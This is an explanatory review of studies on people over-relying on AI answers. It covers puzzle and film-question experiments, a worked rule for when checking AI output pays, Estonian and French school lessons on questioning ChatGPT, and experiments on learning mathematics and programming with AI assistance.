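Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together, so their results do not show which of them helped. Payment alone did little to improve answers to the film questions, which suggests that feedback mattered. However, payment may have helped more with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, because extra effort is more useful for solving a puzzle than for remembering a forgotten film. Feedback could help people notice that the chatbot was often wrong, but at work people seldom learn straight away whether an answer they accepted was right.

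In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit per puzzle lowered accuracy but made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice when they consulted the chatbot (72% with the limit, 75% without).

People's own characteristics also predicted whether they followed wrong answers. In the pooled data, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were more than four times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. The odds were less than half as high for each additional standard deviation of "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mental effort, and about a third as high for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence, measured by a two-minute reasoning test. Trust was the most consistent of the three predictors. In the second experiment, neither of the other two predicted whether people followed the chatbot. However,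 participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so those who had followed the chatbot and believed they had done well may have trusted it more as a result.

Shaw and Nave did not measure how skilled people were at using AI, so their experiments do not show whether skilled users are better at rejecting wrong answers. They list technological ability among the traits that future research should examine.

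### Mistakes in longer answers

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, which, unlike a puzzle, have no single short answer. The researchers had ChatGPT write a plan for each event and then removed a key step by hand. Participants read on screen that such systems can make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information.

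Participants who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the output thoroughly and missed key information. A second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to see the advice or not, and seeing it raised their confidence in the AI and in themselves. A missing step may be harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing on the page looks wrong. To find it, readers have to work out what the plan should contain, which is work the AI was supposed to save them.

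### Making people think first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a feature that makes people think before they can go on, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people liked them less, and they mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, who in Shaw and Nave's data were already less likely to follow wrong answers.

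Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such features did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people with a low need for cognition.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on the plans that many AI tools now show, which list the steps they will take before they carry out a request. 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before they could review the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

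Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Doing both exercises seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so an organisation that chose its prompts by staff preference could end up with the less effective one.

These results are encouraging, but a lower over-reliance rate can also come from indiscriminate suspicion, as it did with Reviewer C.

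### The objection that the errors are too common

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than people had reason to expect. It was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in those by Marcoccia and colleagues. If a system is nearly always right, following it without checking is often the best policy, and people who do so in a laboratory may be applying a good habit in a setting designed to make it fail. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

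Their own data support the objection. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, against 46% for people without it, even though half the chatbot's answers were wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, a chatbot would have raised their average score as long as it was right more than 36% of the time, and one that was right 90% of the time would have raised it to about 67%.

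Marcoccia and colleagues also asked three newer commercial models the film questions in July 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right, judged by the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied either model would have done much better than the participants who had no AI. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

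The objection does not explain all the results. A good habit would include some way of noticing when it has stopped working, but people also failed to notice how bad the advice was. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident at the end. In the third, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

People are also unlikely to look harder when errors are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, according to which people scrutinise automated aids less as they come to trust them more. People may therefore accept an even larger share of a very reliable system's errors, although there would be far fewer of them. The rates at which participants followed wrong advice in these experiments are a poor guide to everyday over-reliance, which could be higher or lower. The same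 caution applies to medical experiments with planted errors, although the participants in those at least know the subject.

Most people know that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. Checking only some of the time may be reasonable, depending on which outputs people check.

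### When checking pays

A simple rule captures the trade-off. Checking an output is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that a check avoids on average.

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error creates an hour of extra work for the employee. The last row of the table instead uses the whole institution's loss, 1,000 minutes, because other people also have to deal with the consequences.

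| Whose loss | Chance of error (p) | Loss (L) | Loss avoided by a check | Cost of a check (c) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 0.20 | 60 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Employee | 0.02 | 60 minutes | 0.96 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Institution | 0.02 | 1,000 minutes | 16 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |

Checking outputs is worthwhile for the employee only if at least about one in ten is wrong, but for the institution it is worthwhile even if only about one in 160 is.

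The rule also helps explain the experiments. Payment raises L for the person doing the task. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which over-reliance fell when checking became more worthwhile. Feedback gives people a better idea of p. Explanations can lower c, but only if they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

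A check can also go wrong by rejecting a right output, which the rule ignores. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a share f of the right outputs, and each such mistake costs r minutes, checking pays when

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × r

If f is 10% and r is 20 minutes, the right-hand side rises from 5 to about 7 minutes at an error rate of 2%, so the institution still gains. But in 100 outputs, the reviewer would reject about ten correct ones and fewer than two incorrect ones, so staff could easily conclude that checking is a nuisance.

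Suppose an employee handles 100 outputs, two of them wrong. Checking them all takes 500 minutes and catches 1.6 errors on average, which saves her 96 minutes and the institution 1,600. If she has to find the 500 minutes herself, it makes sense for her to skip the checks, and most of the loss falls on her colleagues or the people the institution serves. Telling her to be more critical doesn't change this calculation. When errors are rare but cause large losses for others, the institution has to set aside time for checking and accept that staff will get through less work.

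It could instead raise her own L by holding her responsible for errors. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to answer for their accuracy relied less on an automated aid. But if she gets no extra time, this only shifts the burden of checking onto her, and she still won't know how often the system is wrong.

An institution is better placed than a single employee to find out how often an AI tool is wrong. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking every reference that a chatbot writes from memory, but only a quarter of the facts that a more reliable tool extracts from an actual paper. An employee who checks 25 of her 100 outputs will probably find no errors, and may wrongly conclude that there are none. An institution that checks 2,500 out of 10,000 should find about 40, enough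 to estimate the error rate and perhaps to see which kinds of output are most often wrong. It can then have staff check all outputs of those kinds and skip the kinds that are almost never wrong.

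## Two school lessons on questioning ChatGPT, in Estonia and France

A pupil doing homework with ChatGPT has to judge each answer as it comes, without the records an employer can sample to find out which AI outputs need checking. Researchers in Estonia and France tested whether a short lesson helps. The Estonian lesson was a text that took about four minutes to read, and after it students rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers. The French lesson was a two-hour workshop with practice, and after it pupils more often asked a further question when the first answer was likely to be poor.

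### Four minutes of reading in Estonia

Puppart and Aru invited 72 Estonian schools to take part in the experiment reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), and 10 agreed. In October 2024, 42 final-year students completed the experiment online, and the researchers analysed data from 36 of them.

Seventeen students, chosen at random, read only a short introduction to what ChatGPT can do. The other 19 read the same introduction and then learned how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write a good prompt and where it fails, with screenshots of real mistakes. In one screenshot, ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. The 19 also read that ChatGPT can get even simple maths and logic problems wrong and sounds confident when it does. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer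 text and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

The students then saw eight puzzles from a maths competition for seventh- and eighth-graders, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, students either used ChatGPT's answer or picked one of four others. Some errors were obvious. In a puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's solution gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still used its answer.

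| Group | Students | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discrimination | Misjudged answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 17 | 55.9% | 19.1% | 25.0 points | 3.0 |
| Full lesson | 19 | 48.7% | 36.8% | 14.5 points | 3.4 |

The lesson led the average student to accept about 0.3 fewer wrong answers and about 0.7 fewer right ones. Students who had the lesson rejected 44% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 32% in the other group, but they were no better at choosing which ones to reject. This made them more like Reviewer C, who rejects right and wrong outputs alike.

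Only the rise in under-reliance is statistically significant. With so few students, the true effect on over-reliance could range from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the paper's title claims more than the data support. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who read the full lesson in under 30 seconds. That left the more patient readers in the lesson group, which should, if anything, have made the lesson look better.

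The researchers doubted that reading about ChatGPT's mistakes had put students off it in general, because a general aversion should have lowered over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall in their sample, though by less, and 36 students are too few to rule out a general aversion.

The content of the lesson makes this plausible. Students learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes in maths, but not how to recognise one. The tips were to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere, but students were looking at screenshots, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT anything. Many also had trouble with the maths. In the 69 cases where students rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one only 22 times, and guessing among the four options would have produced about 17 right answers.

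Students who took longer to decide seem to have been more doubtful of ChatGPT's answers, but no more accurate. Those who took longer over its wrong answers used fewer of them (a correlation of −.41), and those who took longer over its right answers rejected more of them (.35). Puppart and Aru had expected slower students to make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Students who had the lesson were more likely to say that the text had taught them how to use ChatGPT wisely (3.42 against 2.77 on a four-point scale). A school that judged the lesson by asking its students would have concluded that it worked.

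### What French pupils did without a lesson

In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) observed 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 who had received no such lesson. Each pupil solved six science problems with a version of ChatGPT based on the old GPT-3.5 model. For each problem, the researchers suggested either a precise or a vague prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. The pupils rated each of ChatGPT's answers, then explained the solution in their own words.

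Pupils rated 75.9% of the good answers as useful, but also 71.4% of the poor ones, a difference of only 4.5 percentage points. This count is a little harsh on the pupils, because Abdelghani and colleagues treated the middle of three ratings as acceptance. That rating was for answers that gave general or incomplete information, which is a fair description of a poor answer.

Only 14 of the 63 pupils ever asked ChatGPT a follow-up question, and the pupils asked 22 in total across 378 problems. On average, they solved about half the problems, although ChatGPT could have helped them with every one.

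Writing their own prompts did not help the pupils much either. Their prompts led to a good answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the vague suggestions and 84.4% for the precise ones. A pupil who distrusted a precise suggestion and replaced it would usually have done better to keep it.

### Two hours of practice in France

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues used these results as the starting point for a workshop, which they tested with pupils aged 13 to 15 in one French school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. They discussed flawed outputs as a class, then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, assessed the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. None of the exercises used the science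 problems from the later test.

Two days later, 116 pupils each solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The researchers again suggested a prompt for every problem. Three of the six prompts lacked important information, and nobody told the pupils so.

| | Without workshop | With workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a vague suggested prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
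| Used a precise suggested prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a vague prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The largest difference was in follow-up questions. But the comparison covers only vague prompts, so workshop pupils may also have asked more follow-up questions when the first answer was already good enough.

Workshop pupils also used fewer vague prompts. The gap between their use of precise and vague prompts was 22.9 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for pupils without the workshop. This looks like better discrimination between prompts rather than outputs, but Clerc and colleagues could not distinguish the improvement from chance.

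The evidence is stronger on how pupils judged the chatbot's answers. Pupils in both groups called an answer correct more often when it came from a precise prompt, and the odds ratio for this difference was 2.5 times as large among pupils who took the workshop. The researchers used the type of prompt as a proxy for the quality of the answer, after checking that vague prompts tended to produce poor answers. They counted only cases where the pupil had used the suggested prompt. The result therefore cannot be converted into an over-reliance rate comparable with the Estonian one.

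Among pupils who had not taken the workshop, answers scored 4.3 points out of 20 lower when they rejected a precise prompt than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils' answers scored no lower when they rejected one, perhaps because practice in revising prompts had taught them what a replacement had to contain.

The gain in final scores was about one point out of 20, and its statistical significance depends on the test used. The rank-based test that Clerc and colleagues chose gives a p-value of .04, while an ordinary comparison of the two averages gives about .10. Both groups also had the chatbot throughout, so the scores are weak evidence of how much science the students learned. Research on school mathematics and programming addresses that question more directly.

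The pupils had filled in questionnaires on their attitudes to AI and on how well they monitor their own thinking. Neither measure predicted their behaviour or their final scores (correlations of .01 and .04). But in the earlier study, pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling precise prompts from vague ones (−.49), and those who reported managing their own learning better were somewhat better at it (.30). One study had 63 pupils and the other 116, so it is hard to know which result to believe.

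Several weaknesses make the French result less secure than it looks in the table. The school's timetable, rather than chance, determined which classes attended the workshop, and the researchers did not measure the pupils' science ability beforehand. The 40 pupils without the workshop can only have come from a few classes, so one unusually weak class could account for part of the difference. Roughly a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop (27) were absent on the day of the test, which Clerc and colleagues attribute to end-of-year scheduling. If less diligent pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop group would look better than it was. The comparison group also had no lesson of any kind, so workshop pupils may have asked more questions partly because they knew what the researchers hoped to see.

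### Length, practice, task or age

The obvious difference between the two lessons is length, but a short text can work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students.

The younger pupils had the better result, so being older doesn't explain it either. Younger children may still need different lessons, though. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Those aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did, and tended to call a chatbot trustworthy if it did what its maker intended. Some deliberately built one that gave wrong answers and still called it trustworthy. An 11-year-old who is told that ChatGPT is not always trustworthy could therefore understand something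 quite different from what the teacher means.

The difference between the tasks probably matters more. Estonian students had to accept or refuse an answer, and refusing a right one always meant getting the puzzle wrong, because Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. French pupils who had a doubt could ask another question, and lost only a minute if the first answer was good. Even a vague doubt could therefore help them, whereas doubt helped the Estonian students only when it was accurate. This may explain some of the workshop's apparent advantage.

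The other likely explanation is that the French pupils practised a routine, which they used two days later on problems of a different kind. Telling people about AI's limits seems to make them more wary. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment with 274 people in which trust in AI fell both in the group that role-played the training of a language model and in the control group, perhaps because both activities covered AI's limitations. But in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people who learned where a model tends to fail improved almost only in the subjects the teaching had named.

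Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026, *Think Before You Accept*) changed students' decisions without any lesson about AI. Students in a data science course at an American university wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion, for example, recommended a theory supported by invented references. The researchers randomly assigned some students to justify in writing each decision to accept or reject a suggestion. The main comparison covers 129 students.

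| Group | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 65% | 81% | 16 points |
| Written justification | 41% | 86% | 45 points |

Unlike the Estonian students, these students became better at telling good suggestions from bad. They had to question each suggestion separately, whereas a general warning applies equally to all of them. But many of their written reasons were superficial, and they still accepted two in five flawed suggestions. Tao and colleagues tested students only while they had to give reasons, so the experiment does not show whether students would be more careful afterwards.

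Together, these studies suggest that practice on concrete cases works better than general warnings, but nobody has yet compared the two directly. A researcher could give half the pupils the French workshop and the other half a text with the same information, then test both groups on the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

### Whether the effect lasts

Puppart and Aru tested their students within minutes of the lesson, and Clerc and colleagues tested theirs after two days. Tests this early can't measure whether a habit lasts until the end of term, and a habit that doesn't would be of little use to a school.

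Two larger trials in China include later tests. In *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, Xiong (2026) enrolled 480 vocational-college students in 24 classes and assigned the classes at random. Some classes received four weekly sessions with a step-by-step guide to making decisions, which the teachers gradually withdrew. Students later judged ten pieces of AI advice without the guide. Some of the advice was correct, and some contained factual errors or ignored a constraint. To get credit, students had to take the right action, reach the right judgement and explain it adequately, so those who distrusted all the advice would score badly. Students also took a delayed test of decision-making without AI or the guide.

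The design fits the question better than either school study, but the registry entry contains no results. Xiong registered the trial at the end of August 2026, after collecting the data, so readers cannot verify that the main outcomes were fixed in advance. More students also dropped out of the AI group that did not use the guide. Each AI group had 120 students, and 103 completed the advice test in that group, compared with 114 in the group that used the guide.

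*Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* (Chen et al., 2026) is a registry entry for a planned trial with about 3,000 pupils in the seventh and eighth grades, half of whom would receive a single 45-minute lesson from their usual teacher. The researchers intended to reward pupils for checking AI-generated content correctly and to test them again after three months. This entry also contains no results. One passage gives the number of classes as 60, while another gives it as 50 and calls the lesson an "anti-fraud" module. If the researchers carry out the trial as described, it could at least show whether one lesson still affects behaviour months later.

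### What school systems do, and what they measure

In February 2025, without waiting for such results, Estonia's president, Alar Karis, announced AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), a programme that the education ministry runs with companies and private donors. It began with upper secondary schools. It is now expanding to vocational schools, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht.

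The programme gave students in the tenth and eleventh grades a learning app called ITI, which asks them questions so that they work out the answer themselves. Ivo Visak, who heads the programme, reports in the article *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* ("real intelligence first, then artificial") that about 12,500 students opened an account, between 4,000 and 5,700 used the app each month in spring 2026, and they rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average. Their most common complaint was that it asks too many questions. In the ERR interview *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*, Visak also described students who deliberately avoid AI and others who use whatever makes schoolwork easier.

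None of these figures measures whether students can spot a wrong answer. A higher satisfaction score would not be reassuring, because in the study by Pitts and colleagues, the more satisfied students had followed more bad advice. An app that annoys students by making them think may be working as intended.

Visak writes that some schools have students argue with AI, check its answers and compare its account of a subject with original sources. These exercises resemble the French workshop more than the Estonian text. Schools vary widely, however. A participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools for Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), and found that at some schools people did not know how to create an account.

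According to *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*, a report on the first year in the local newspaper Kuulutaja, the programme at first treated AI literacy mainly as using the apps and writing suitable prompts, which is closer to fluency. It now aims to cover AI's effects on society, the environment and democracy as well, but this broader idea of literacy still doesn't guarantee practice in judging answers. Jaan Aru, who tested the four-minute text with Puppart, leads the study of the programme's impact, so the people running the programme have good reason to know that information alone may not be enough.

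Studies elsewhere also usually rely on what people say about themselves. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluates one-off workshops in three state schools with a survey of 205 pupils beforehand and 163 afterwards. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, write that evaluations of AI training for teachers rely largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They instead examined 214 chatbots that 87 university-level educators built on an online course, and more than 17,000 messages between people and those chatbots.

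A test can also be too easy to measure learning. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025), pupils did so well at recognising good prompts before the lesson that they had little room to improve. The researchers then added questions in which pupils had to assess and rewrite a prompt.

In May 2025, the European Commission and the OECD published a draft framework of common goals for teaching AI literacy in schools. It covers engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it, and one of its aims is that pupils can decide whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output. The framework does not test pupils, but PISA, the OECD's programme of tests for 15-year-olds, is due to assess some of these skills in 2029. Its media and AI literacy assessment will have pupils work in a simulated online environment.

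Such a test needs both sound and faulty material, and the rates at which pupils reject each should be reported separately. Counting only the errors pupils catch would make the Estonian lesson look mildly helpful.

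## School mathematics and programming learned with AI help

In the Estonian experiment, students who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT usually replaced it with another wrong one. More suspicion would not have helped them, but more mathematics would. Many people now learn with AI at hand, and they may not pick up the knowledge they need to catch its errors. That worry rests on three claims:

1. Spotting an error takes knowledge of the subject.
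2. People build that knowledge through effort.
3. AI often removes the effort.

*Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students* reports on interviews with 15 students, all of whom had seen ChatGPT give outdated or invented information. Many said that its errors sounded plausible and were hard to detect without deeper knowledge of the subject, so students avoided it when learning the basics of a topic. Anyone can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but a student needs to know some algebra to notice that a solution divides by zero.

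Older research supports the claim about effort. In studies cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), people did better later if they had worked out an answer than if they had only read it. Microsoft's evidence review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), reports that students' reasoning can suffer when they use AI in ways that bypass the struggle of acquiring a skill. Whether AI removes that effort depends on the tool and on how people use it, and experiments are the most useful evidence on this question.

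### Mathematics in a Turkish secondary school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large secondary school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to three groups, which differed only in what pupils could use during practice. One group used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of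 solutions. The control group used its textbooks and notes.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the difference Bastani and colleagues estimated. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Exam scores were low to begin with, so the 17% drop is 5.4 points out of 100, with a plausible range of about 1 to 10 points. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but no better in the exam.

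GPT Base could have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods or by doing the work for them. When the researchers typed the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", GPT-4 got the problem right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered pupils' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If pupils had learned wrong methods from these errors, their exam scores should have fallen too. The arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as the logical ones, although pupils of this age know arithmetic fairly well and could have caught them. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were simply copying.

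The pupils who copied arithmetic errors presumably knew enough multiplication to catch them. Knowledge of a subject may be necessary for catching many errors, but people also have to check for them.

GPT Tutor helped only after pupils had shown their work and said where they were stuck. It then gave as little information as possible and never the full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, so it rarely misled anyone. The two tools differed both in accuracy and in how much of the solution they revealed, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of these differences. The exam results on problems where GPT-4 had made logical errors suggest that withholding the answer mattered more than accuracy.

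Pupils misjudged how much they had learned. Those who used GPT Base did not think it had reduced their learning, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not.

GPT-4 is now an old model. In *Beyond Final Answers*, several ChatGPT models, the newest of them o1-preview from 2024, solved 85.5% of the college algebra problems they were given, but only 56.6% of their tutoring conversations were free of errors. A current model would mislead pupils less often, but it would also make copying more rewarding, and copying seems to have caused the harm. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical summary of many studies, found no clear difference in how much students learned with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, but that is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

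### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Employees also learn on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this kind of learning with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, as fast as they could. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write both programs for them. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

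The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not clearly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished the second program, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, in which people had to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin included these questions to help measure whether people could catch an AI system's mistakes, and none of the other experiments comes closer to measuring this. They suggest that people without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The result is tentative because the researchers had not planned to compare question types. They also did not ask anyone to review code written by an AI, so it is still an inference that people with weaker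 quiz scores would miss more AI errors.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses the experiment to distinguish "deskilling", in which an expert loses skill by no longer practising, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good. Deskilling may have happened to doctors who found fewer growths on their own after months of working with AI. The distinction is useful, but the article's headline, that juniors who use AI never learn to debug, greatly overstates the result. The programmers took the quiz straight after a single short session, and more than half of them had at least seven years of experience.

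It is also not the usual result. Maier and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of programming studies in which AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on learning.

Averages may hide large differences between people. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the participants who used AI by what they asked it for.

| How they used AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
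|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

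The two top scorers worked almost exactly like the four people who had AI write everything, except that they then asked about the code. People who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated the whole task. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those curious enough to ask how the code works might have scored well anyway.

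Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which can write code without users having to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

### Showing people how much they hand over

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues tried to change how people used an unrestricted assistant, which neither of the experiments above attempted, in an experiment with 704 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants practised ten fraction problems with an assistant that explained how to approach each one but gave the complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for it. They then solved six new problems without AI.

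After each practice problem, some participants read a short comment written by a language model. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. The researchers called this metacognitive feedback. Other participants earned points for each correct answer: 10 if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

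| Group | People | Practice problems with a request for the complete answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | none possible | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback asked for fewer complete answers and scored 5 or 6 percentage points higher on the test, or about a third of a problem out of six. This brought them roughly back to the level of people who had practised without AI.

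The statistical support for both effects is thin. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of each effect, and the p-values were .026 for requests and .030 for test scores. Two-sided tests would have roughly doubled these values, putting both above the usual threshold of .05.

The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit of asking for complete answers. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next one too in 69.7% of cases, compared with 55.9% among people with feedback. The feedback did not make people better at predicting their own scores, or more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

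The points had no clear effect on requests for answers or on test scores. They made people use the assistant less overall, but those people still asked for complete answers on 63% of the problems where they sought help, compared with 51% in the group that had only feedback.

Unlike in Turkey, plain access to AI did not clearly lower test scores. This is probably because fewer than 40% of the people with AI alone ever asked for a complete answer. In Turkey, most conversations with GPT Base included a bare request for the answer or a repeat of the question. Among everyone with AI, those who asked for complete answers more often did worse on the test. But people who are bad at fractions have more reason to ask, and the researchers had no measure of how good people were beforehand.

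In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. Their skills developed less when the help replaced their own reasoning, although this too is an association.

### Judging the news after a month with a chatbot

Unlike a quiz on fractions, which measures knowledge, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) measured judgement directly, though of news items rather than AI output. In this Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether headlines and their images were genuine, with and without a chatbot's help.

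*The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, from MIT News, reports that people were 21% more accurate with a chatbot. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of them felt they were improving even as they got worse.

The researchers found that conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions were associated with better unaided judgement later, even when the questions slowed people down at the time. Direct answers were more likely to make people rely on the chatbot. One participant said the chatbot had stressed checking several sources but had taught them little about examining the images themselves. Similarly, the Estonian text told students that ChatGPT makes mistakes but did not teach them how to recognise one.

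The study measured the decline by comparing the same people before and after, so tiredness or harder items in the final week could account for part of it. People who had grown used to help may also have tried less hard without it, and reduced effort is easier to reverse than a lost skill. The researchers used only about 50 news items, and they acknowledge that their participants came only from the United States and the United Kingdom.

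A longer study suggests that such changes depend on the student. The Russian magazine Afisha Daily describes a study in the journal *SAGE Open* in which 90 master's students, in teams of five, used ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other tools for group assignments over an academic year. Over the year, the students as a whole copied finished answers less often and asked AI to compare options or verify a claim more often. Students with good grades kept evaluating the AI's answers, but among those with low grades, the share of deep engagement, in which they checked and reworked the answers, fell from 33.2% to 8.9%.

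The study had no control group, and all the students were in education programmes. The researchers say it does not prove that AI weakened anyone's abilities. Students who are doing badly may check less because they are losing interest in the course. Still, a university that looked only at the average would have seen improvement and missed the students who had nearly stopped checking.

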